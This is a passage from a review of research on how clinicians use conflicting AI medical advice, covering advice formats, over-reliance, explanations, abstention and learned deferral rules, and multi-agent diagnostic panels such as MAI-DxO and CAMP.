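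Doctors need the tool least in straightforward cases, where they can already follow guidelines. A hospital that looked only at the first row would still have bought it with some confidence.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

The second part of the study tested what 228 US critical care physicians did with this advice. It used six complex cases based on real patients, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis specialists, who did not see the tool's output, had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it matched one of the top-rated treatments for that case.

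The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. The first showed the single treatment with the lowest estimated death rate. The second showed the two or three best treatments as options to consider, and the third showed the one to three worst as options to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without the tool. The last column estimates the result if physicians had always followed the advice.

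| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

None of the formats led to significantly better or worse decisions than working unaided. The single recommendation came closest, with a lead of about nine points (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). It was significantly better than showing options to avoid.

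The gap between the two columns in the first row is more surprising. The advice these physicians received would have led to an optimal decision less than a third of the time, yet they made optimal decisions more than half the time. If they had ignored the tool, the figure would be expected to be about 47%, but they chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when working unaided. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so there was some over-reliance even in the group that did best.

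### Adapting poor advice

To find out how the physicians compensated, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a decision adjacent if it was one step from the tool's recommendation on one axis and matched it on the other. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but add a vasopressor.

When the advice was good, physicians chose treatments adjacent to the recommended one less often than unaided colleagues did (21.3% against 48.7%), partly because more of them followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they chose adjacent treatments more often (38.8% against 25.5%). The second difference could be due to chance, but the contrast between the effects of good and poor advice was clearly significant. After poor advice, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those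 further away.

The study describes "advice adaptation", in which a physician sees a recommendation that conflicts with their plan, looks at the patient again, and moves part of the way towards the recommendation. In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection, a blood pressure of 71 over 53 and faint crackles in her lungs. The share of physicians who chose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond was 24 percentage points higher when the screen showed a single recommendation. The tool could not recommend a conditional plan like that, so the physicians must have worked it out themselves.

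Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and five of them had received a single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 25 physicians thought aloud while using several kinds of AI output on sepsis cases. They too used the output for more than accepting or rejecting a plan, for example to resolve contradictions in the patient's data and to consider alternatives.

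The evidence for adaptation is still fairly weak. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it is based on six cases. No physician recorded a plan before seeing the advice, so the shift is a difference between groups. Adapting the advice also helped here because good treatments were often one step away from the bad ones the tool recommended. Moving halfway towards a completely wrong recommendation would make the decision worse.

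If clinicians often adapt a tool's advice, the two reliance rates miss some of what happens in treatment decisions. For example, a clinician who planned to give no fluid might give half a litre after a tool recommends a full litre, which is neither accepting nor refusing the advice. The rates work better for diagnosis, where a scan either shows a bleed or does not.

### Why several options did not help

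Physicians who saw a list of suggested treatments were more likely to choose one of them, whether the list was good or poor. On the cases with poor lists, 17.8% of decisions made with the list matched a listed treatment, compared with 1.8% of unaided decisions. The researchers had expected lists to be safer than a single recommendation, because a list is more likely to contain something useful and the physician still has to choose. Listing options to avoid also steered physicians away from good treatments. When the tool warned against a treatment that the specialists rated highly, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

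Some physicians who saw several options disliked the contradictions between them. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Such a list leaves the physician's original question unanswered and raises the further question of why the tool considers opposite treatments about equally safe. The researchers think that working this out took attention away from the patient. Only six of the 228 physicians complained of this kind of confusion, and four others took the advice as a sign that the case had no right answer, which may have been reasonable.

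Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Ruth's case, although in her case the opposing advice, a litre of fluid or a diuretic, comes from two tools. It suggests that showing her doctor both recommendations on one screen may not help much if the screen doesn't indicate what each tool was meant to achieve. A satisfaction survey might not reveal the problem, since physicians rated all three formats about equally usable.

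Radiologists also were not significantly more accurate with a list of AI diagnoses than without AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 published image cases. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Part of this gap may come from the cases, because the model made more errors when it produced lists and those errors may have been more tempting.

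### Explanations

Hospitals and developers commonly propose three remedies for over-reliance on AI: explaining the advice, training doctors, and having doctors decide before they see the advice. Researchers have tested explanations the most, but no trial described here shows that any of the three reliably protects doctors from wrong advice.

In the most favourable result, from Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But the model was also right more often when asked to reason step by step, on 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first choice on its lists. On cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit, and radiologists scored 94.0% with it and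 95.8% with lists. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. Even so, some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from the model giving better answers rather than from radiologists scrutinising them better.

A larger study separates the effect of an AI tool's answer from the effect of its explanation more cleanly, because only the explanation changed. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for other skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. All participants saw the tool's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that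 had influenced the tool, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

Written explanations persuaded the public to follow the tool more closely but did not help them tell good answers from bad ones. When the tool was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with an explanation and 8.6 with the answer alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one.

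Physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the bare answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong answers barely lowered their accuracy in any format. Clinical expertise may have protected them, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but the test was weak because the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Working alone from a photograph, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. Each saw about 2.5 wrong answers from the tool, so at that accuracy the whole group would have had only about 44 right first answers for those errors to overturn.

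The physicians also left much of the tool's good advice unused. The tool was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about 33% after they saw its answer. They often seem to have compromised by adding the tool's diagnosis lower on their lists. The share of cases with the right diagnosis in their top three rose from 16% to about 60%.

Written explanations did help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 with an explanation. Even when the tool was wrong, confidence tracked accuracy better with explanations than with the other formats. This could help in arbitration, because doctors who know which of their answers are doubtful know which cases to show a colleague.

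Doctors can check the citations an AI tool gives to explain its answer. In the CORA study, the tool was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. When CORA was wrong and physicians had the right answer themselves, those who saw no support for CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been quicker to call its source supportive. Still, telling physicians to check the source is not enough if a source can appear to support a wrong answer.

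Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses an alert about a deteriorating patient, explained by two methods that named different causes or ranked the same causes differently. The clinicians were not much concerned by the disagreement, provided that the alert was accurate. The alert was always accurate in the scenarios, but on a ward nobody knows whether an alert is accurate when it goes off. The clinicians thought explanations were most useful for complex patients, junior staff, and building trust in a new tool, and they expected to need explanations less once they had learned from experience how reliable a tool was.

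### Training and experience

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of them had AI training. Measuring a course's effect would require giving the same flawed advice to doctors who had not taken it.

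The evidence that clinical experience protects against wrong AI advice is better, though it comes from comparing existing groups. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced mammogram readers kept more of their accuracy than beginners did, but more than half of the experienced readers' answers were still wrong. Radiologists resisted wrong advice about chest X-rays more often than other doctors did. When Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as their physicians, the students followed the AI more than the physicians had, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital can't produce experience with a short course. It can only decide who sees which cases, and a rule that sends cases where the tools disagree to whoever is on call will often send them to the people most easily misled.

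Tools might also help people build the knowledge that protects them from wrong advice. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues in which fourth-year medical students in China used either an AI that answered their questions or one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after AI access ended, 24.6% of those who had started with the questioning version solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The result rests on a single test case, and the analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial. The trial also measured how well students diagnosed without AI and did not test whether they could resist wrong advice.

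### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having doctors decide before seeing the tool's answer should, in principle, keep that answer from shaping how they read the case. W. Michael Brode recommends this approach in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as Bihorac reports, and so do Xu and colleagues. The trials support it less than one might expect.

Everett and colleagues directly compared having the AI give the first opinion with having the clinician give it. Clinicians scored 3 points higher when the AI went first. The difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When clinicians went first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores on those parts rose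 in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Two features of the trial favoured letting the AI go first. The AI was accurate on its own and the researchers had planted no errors, so clinicians who relied on it usually got good advice. When the clinician went first, the AI saw the clinician's answers, which made its opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues did not test having both commit to an answer before either saw the other's.

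Xu and colleagues also varied whether the AI's advice came first and found no difference in final accuracy for physicians or the public. They found signs that physicians deferred more when the advice came first, especially with written explanations, where the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher. But they classed people as deferential if the AI was also right on every case those people got right. The task was so hard that a physician could meet this definition just by getting wrong the two or three cases that the AI got wrong. In a third experiment, which Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recordings of heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable. Giving their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

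Deciding first may therefore do little for the doctor, and the strongest reason for it is that other people can use the recorded answer. Without that record, a hospital can't calculate how often its doctors abandon correct answers or reject correct advice, and a second clinician can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with the tool reached the same answer independently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took about a minute longer on average when the clinician went first, and that difference could have been due to chance. In Ruth's case, the doctor would type a line about the likely diagnosis and the planned treatment before opening the four outputs.

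## Tools that withhold an answer or hand the case over

If wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors, one remedy is to withhold it. A tool can abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, or a rule can hand the case to someone likely to do better. Most tests of these ideas use a single tool and calculate the results from old cases for which clinicians' answers are on record. Some studies include several clinicians who could be given the case, but none described here includes several clinical tools whose answers conflict.

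### Answering only above a confidence threshold

The simplest method sets a minimum confidence, below which the tool gives no answer. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

The invented figures below are for a tool that reads 1,000 head scans. Clinicians read the scans the tool leaves unanswered and get 12% of them wrong, no matter which ones they are.

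| Minimum confidence | Scans answered (coverage) | Tool's errors (selective risk) | Clinicians' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) | 0 | 100 |
| 70% | 850 (85%) | 51 (6%) | 18 | 69 |
| 90% | 600 (60%) | 18 (3%) | 48 | 66 |
| 98% | 300 (30%) | 6 (2%) | 84 | 90 |

Coverage and selective risk both fall as the threshold rises, but total errors are lowest at 90%. Raising the threshold to 98% passes another 300 scans to clinicians, who get 36 of them wrong, compared with the 12 the tool would have got wrong. A maker could truthfully advertise a selective risk of 2% for a setting that leaves patients worse off.

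If Ruth's bleeding score of 0.48 were a calibrated probability, she would have a 52% chance of having no bleed, and the tool would abstain at any of these thresholds. But a confidence threshold can't catch errors the tool makes with high confidence, which is the danger if her metal clip has made the score meaningless.

Better measures of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases that clinicians have to take. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Their method deferred 36% of patients, while a similar method without the uncertainty information deferred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one figure.)

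The unanswered cases could also go to a second, more expensive AI model instead of a person. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence in medical AI models, cites work by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which using the same confidence signal to pass medical questions to such a model did not improve cost-efficiency.

### Prediction sets

Instead of giving one answer or none, a tool can list every diagnosis that it can't rule out. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the list so that it contains the right diagnosis for a stated share of patients, such as 90%. One simple version works like this:

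1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the tool did not see in training. For each, note the probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 90%.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the tool gives at least that probability.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.20. A tool gives pneumonia 0.45, a urinary infection 0.30 and endocarditis 0.15 as the source of Ruth's infection, with the rest spread over rarer causes. Her list contains only pneumonia and urinary infection.

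The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so she has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even if the tool is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor tool produces long lists.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it does not mean that Ruth's own list has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients are typical and 50 have had heart surgery. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the first group and 52% of the second, the average is 90%, but the tool's output does not show that the lists for surgical patients miss the right diagnosis almost half the time. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group it can identify, if it has enough past patients in each.

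The guarantee also lapses when the new patients differ from the old ones, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner or opened a transplant unit. Even when it holds, somebody has to choose from the list. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw several options did no better than those working unaided.

### Handing the case to whoever is more likely to be right

A confidence threshold takes no account of who receives the case. If a tool is 70% sure of a diagnosis and the clinician on duty is right in 60% of similar cases, abstaining makes things worse. If the tool is 90% sure and the clinician would be right 97% of the time, the case should go to the clinician even though the tool is confident. Learned deferral makes this comparison for each patient:

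hand over if P(clinician is right on this case) ≥ P(tool's best answer is right on this case)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard method for learning this rule, published by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The method needs past cases with the patient's data, the true diagnosis and the clinician's answer. The tool has one output for each diagnosis and another for handing the case over. On each training case, the method strengthens the output for the true diagnosis, and if the clinician was right, it also strengthens the hand-over output. For a new patient, the tool follows whichever output is strongest. It therefore tends to hand over the kinds of case that clinicians got right and the tool had difficulty classifying.

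Dividing cases between people and tools may also work better than having both work on every case. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a large analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described an early medical version, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses an existing tool's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the tool's answer or defer to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a more recent system that applies the same idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the AI model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the patients between them cut the number radiologists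 had to assess by 74% to 92%.

Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, tried to predict when a radiologist would disagree with a tool, so that attention could go to those findings. They studied 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital that used a chest X-ray tool called DrAid. On average, the tool and the radiologist's final report disagreed on 6.5% of judgements about whether a finding was present. The median across findings was 2.6%.

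In the proposed pipeline, the radiologist would have to answer yes or no about any serious finding on which the system predicted disagreement. Minor findings with predicted disagreement would appear lower on the screen. If the system predicted agreement, it would automatically add the tool's positive findings to the report, and the radiologist could remove them. Overruling a trustworthy AI prediction about a serious finding would trigger a second opinion.

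Sanchez and colleagues estimated in a simulation that this would reduce radiologists' work by 4.8%. They assumed a predictor that caught 80% of disagreements and raised false alarms on 3% of agreements. In 1,000 judgements with 65 disagreements, it would catch 52, miss 13 and raise about 28 false alarms. They also estimated how long each step would take.

The low disagreement rate is hard to interpret because one radiologist read more than 99% of the X-rays and could see the tool's findings before finishing each report. Some of the agreement may have come from automation bias. A pipeline trained on such data would predict agreement on the tool's errors that the radiologist usually accepts, and would add those errors to reports automatically. Learned deferral avoids this problem by using the true diagnosis in training.

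### A test on radiologists' own readings

Researchers usually test learned deferral with simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' recorded judgements of 14 findings on 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance.

| Who judged the findings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
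| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI advice | 92.3% |
| Deferral rule choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist | 92.0% |
| Deferral rule that could also choose a radiologist with AI advice | 97.5% |

The ordinary deferral rule was no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect it was trained on too few images. Adding the third option raised accuracy by more than 5 points and sent 38% of the judgements to radiologists.

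The successful rule may have been very simple. A version that used only the type of finding, out of 14, and not the image also scored 97.5%, so it must have worked like a fixed list of who should judge each finding. A hospital could print such a list for its staff to check, which is not possible with most learned rules, but it would need its own data to write one. Sun and colleagues had to average the readings of different radiologists into one imaginary reader because no radiologist had read enough of the images. A list that suits this average may not suit the radiologist on duty. The third option again gave the best results on two larger collections, at 98.8% and 96.9%, but for those collections the researchers had simulated both the AI and the radiologists who saw its advice.

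### Choosing between a tool, a generalist and a specialist

With several possible judges, the most accurate one is not always the best choice, because some errors do more harm than others and some people are harder to reach. A rule can put all of this on one scale:

expected cost = P(miss) × harm of a miss + P(false alarm) × harm of a false alarm + cost of asking

Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with scans like Ruth's have a bleed, and that a missed bleed counts as 100 points of harm and a false alarm as 10. Asking the generalist on call adds 2 points for time and delay, and asking a neuroradiologist at home in the evening adds 8.

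| Judge | Misses per 100 patients | False alarms per 100 patients | Cost of errors per patient | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 12 | 7 | 12.70 | 0 | 12.70 |
| Generalist | 6 | 10.5 | 7.05 | 2 | 9.05 |
| Neuroradiologist | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.85 | 8 | 9.85 |

The rule sends Ruth's scan to the generalist. During the day, when the penalty for asking the neuroradiologist might be only 4 points, the scan would go to the neuroradiologist, for a total penalty of 5.85. The tool would keep an easy scan, where its errors carry an average penalty of less than 2 points, because asking even a perfect generalist would carry a higher penalty.

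The points are value judgements, and changing them can change the best choice. If a missed bleed counted as 200 points, the neuroradiologist would be the best choice in the evening too.

*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) uses a cost formula of this kind to choose between an AI tool and 12 human graders when checking eye photographs for glaucoma. It chooses only from graders who are available. On 899 test images, it sent 43.7% of cases to a person and raised accuracy from 75.5% for the tool alone to 96.0%.

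The overall figures overstate the system's performance, because only one of the three image collections came with graders' own diagnoses. On that collection of 336 images, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 95.8%. The published rates imply that false alarms fell from 86 to 6, while missed cases of glaucoma rose from 4 to 8 out of 51. Both changes occurred because the tool handed cases to human graders, who were more cautious about diagnosing glaucoma than it was. An older deferral method had a slightly lower total cost on these images.

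Handing more cases to people adds little accuracy after a certain point. When Zhan limited how many cases the system could hand over, accuracy was 89.7% with 20% of cases going to graders, 94.2% with 34% and 94.7% with 48%. Some rival methods also relied heavily on one person, including one that sent 88% of its deferred cases to the same grader.

### Why several experts are harder to learn than one

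*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a tool together with a rule for choosing among several experts weakens the tool's own predictions. With one expert this happens only under particular conditions, but with several it is inherent, because the system also has to learn which expert to rely on. The paper's remedy is to pick one reliable expert for each training case, which makes the task similar to the one-expert problem.

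Training data are also expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that standard training needs every expert's answer on every case. For 12 graders and 10,000 images, that would be 120,000 readings. The paper proposes methods that ask only some of the experts about each case.

A hospital can avoid this training by combining prediction sets with records of its clinicians' past diagnoses. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that sends a case to an expert when the tool's list contains more than one diagnosis. The method then checks how well each expert has told those diagnoses apart. If Ruth's list contains pneumonia and urinary infection, an expert's skill at recognising heart disease is irrelevant.

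The method counts only past cases where both the true diagnosis and the expert's answer were on Ruth's list. If a doctor often mistook pneumonia for heart failure, which is not on the list, those mistakes would not be counted and her record would look better than it should. The comparison also doesn't help if Ruth has endocarditis, which the list left out.

A tool can hand over part of a case instead of all of it. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures on medical images and hands only the doubtful areas to experts. Its tests used computer-generated outlines and clinicians' existing annotations in place of new corrections from experts.

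### What 259 clinicians did when a tool withheld its predictions

The calculations above assume that a clinician who receives a case judges it as if there were no tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of them.

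Each clinician assessed nine written cases taken from real patients. They had no AI for the first three. For the other six, a tool estimated the likelihood of each possible cause. Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that was probably wrong. Clinicians were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 125 saw every prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions, and still saw the tool's other predictions for that patient. Before starting, this second group had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

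The table shows decisions about the conditions for which the tool's predictions were bad.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Gave a treatment that was not needed | Missed a treatment that was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Bad predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Bad predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Bad predictions led to more unnecessary treatment and more missed treatment. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but missed treatment stayed about 11 points above the level without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

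They suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed that it did not mean this. Others may have given too much weight to the predictions they could see. For example, a doctor whose screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may prescribe only a diuretic. An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, on a wildlife conservation task, found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI advice, but participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it.

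*OmniMed-Jev* concludes from the clinicians' results that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". That is a little harsh, because withholding the bad predictions greatly reduced unnecessary treatment compared with showing them, and left missed treatment about the same. A hospital that already shows clinicians every prediction would probably do better to withhold the doubtful ones. A hospital without the tool has a harder decision, because it would have to weigh the additional missed treatments against the good predictions, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to about 86%.

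Jabbour and colleagues gave the tool an advantage by using the correct answers to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some bad ones and hide more good ones. But every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the later misses. The statistical tests compared each group with the no-AI baseline, so there is some doubt about whether the improvement from 50% to 55% is real.

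When the tool withheld predictions, clinicians who had used decision support tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often, compared with 13 points for those who had never used them. Experience may teach people what an abstention means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training. Changing the screen might be cheaper, for example by listing pneumonia as "not yet assessed", though the study did not test other wordings.

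### Harder cases, skewed cases and tired readers

Clinicians' past accuracy may also be a poor guide because the cases handed to them are no longer a normal mixture. Zhan's glaucoma data suggest that whether these cases are also harder for people depends on the source of the difficulty. On images that were unlike the tool's training data or for which its output was uncertain, the tool made many more serious errors, while the human graders did about as well as usual. On eyes whose anatomy suggested a high risk of glaucoma, nearly all graders, human or AI, did worse. Deferral is therefore most useful when the difficulty comes from the tool's training and the patient would look ordinary to a specialist.

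Deferral can also change how common a disease is among the cases that clinicians see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over about 10% of all X-rays, they handed over between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a skewed mixture affects people's judgement by having 226 members of the public sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the galaxies were smooth, 62% when 90% were smooth, and 79% when 10% were smooth. After a long run of the same answer, people seem to have doubted themselves and switched, often wrongly.

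This result may not carry over to hospitals. If a collapsed lung were as common in the test X-rays as in training, about 12 to 16 of every 100 deferred X-rays would show one, far from a 90% majority. Participants also had no warning that the mixture might be uneven and never learned whether they were right. Research on visual search, including a study of mammography, has found the opposite error, in which people miss things because they are rare. A clinician who knows roughly how common a disease is among deferred cases should be less likely to make either error, and a hospital can easily provide that figure.

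Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral rule based on average accuracy would hand clinicians too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a rule that allows for this. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837. AUROC is the chance that a patient with a finding gets a higher score than a patient without it. The simulation exaggerated the radiologist's tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. The rule was also tested on the recorded answers of real people sorting everyday pictures. It improved accuracy by 3.8 points for one person and 1.8 for another, but the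 gain for a third was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Without information on whether the person's recent answers were right, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain from a timetable, without tracking anyone. Tracking is more useful when someone departs from their usual pattern, but it works only on cases that the person receives. If the rule stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her a few. They also warn that employers could use tracking records to monitor individual staff, and that giving the tool more cases as people tire leaves fewer people checking its mistakes.

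## Panels of AI agents and AI arbiters

Unlike a radiologist, an AI arbiter doesn't get tired in the late morning. Developers often build one as a panel of agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, for example to reason as a cardiologist, and a panel typically works in four steps:

1. The designers or a coordinating agent choose the roles.
2. Each agent reads the case and writes an opinion.
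3. The agents read one another's opinions and respond, sometimes over several rounds.
4. The coordinating agent writes the final answer, or software counts the agents' votes.

In all the panels described below, one model plays every role. None had to settle a conflict between separately developed clinical tools like the four in Ruth's case. The evidence therefore shows how an AI system handles conflicting opinions it wrote itself or, in the persuasion experiments, opinions attributed to clinicians.

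### Microsoft's simulated panel

The best-known panel is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced this system, in which one language model plays five medical roles. One role, the Test-Chooser, selects up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. After a structured debate, the panel must agree to ask a question, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. It may commit to a diagnosis only if its certainty is above a threshold. In one version, several panels work in parallel and another panel gives the final diagnosis.

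When the roles disagree about a diagnosis, they can therefore order the test that would show which is right. Voting rules and screening arbiters use only the evidence already collected, although one more fact would settle many disagreements. For Ruth, the most useful step might be to ask when her confusion began.

MAI-DxO's main test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary, and a second model that holds the full case reveals further findings only in reply to specific requests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases and physicians with reference materials in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

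It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the debate. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the panel design adding to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The physicians were also generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The accuracy of final diagnoses can't show how often the debate saved a correct answer or led the panel to abandon one.

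The cases were simulated, so they also can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

### Weighing reasons instead of counting votes

A panel can also leave its disputes to a single agent. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) describe a system called CAMP, in which one agent acts as the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of a patient. The system receives a patient's hospital notes and a list that mixes the real diagnoses with wrong ones, and must accept or reject each diagnosis.

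The attending agent first makes its own judgement on every diagnosis. It then chooses three specialists to suit the case and tells each one which evidence to look at. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral if it lies outside the specialty or the evidence is too thin. Every vote comes with a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason. The votes lead to one of three outcomes:

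| Votes of the three specialists | Result |
|---|---|
| Two or three take the same side, and nobody opposes them | The specialists' view stands |
| Two or three are neutral | The attending agent's first judgement stands |
| At least one votes to keep and at least one to refuse | The attending agent examines the notes and all three arguments, then decides |

A single dissent is enough to reopen a question that a majority vote would have closed. In one case, the panel disagreed over a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists voted to reject it because the patient had no signs of inflammation in the rest of the body and imaging showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist voted to keep it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending agent correctly accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that redness and swelling were direct evidence for mastitis,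 while an abscess or fever would appear only in a more advanced case.

That is sound clinical reasoning, and a vote would have missed it. But Lu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method, and it doesn't show how often the attending agent wrongly overrules a majority. The overall results on 2,000 cases are a better guide. They use F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, on a scale of 0 to 100.

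| Underlying model | One agent | Majority vote | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | 91.3 |

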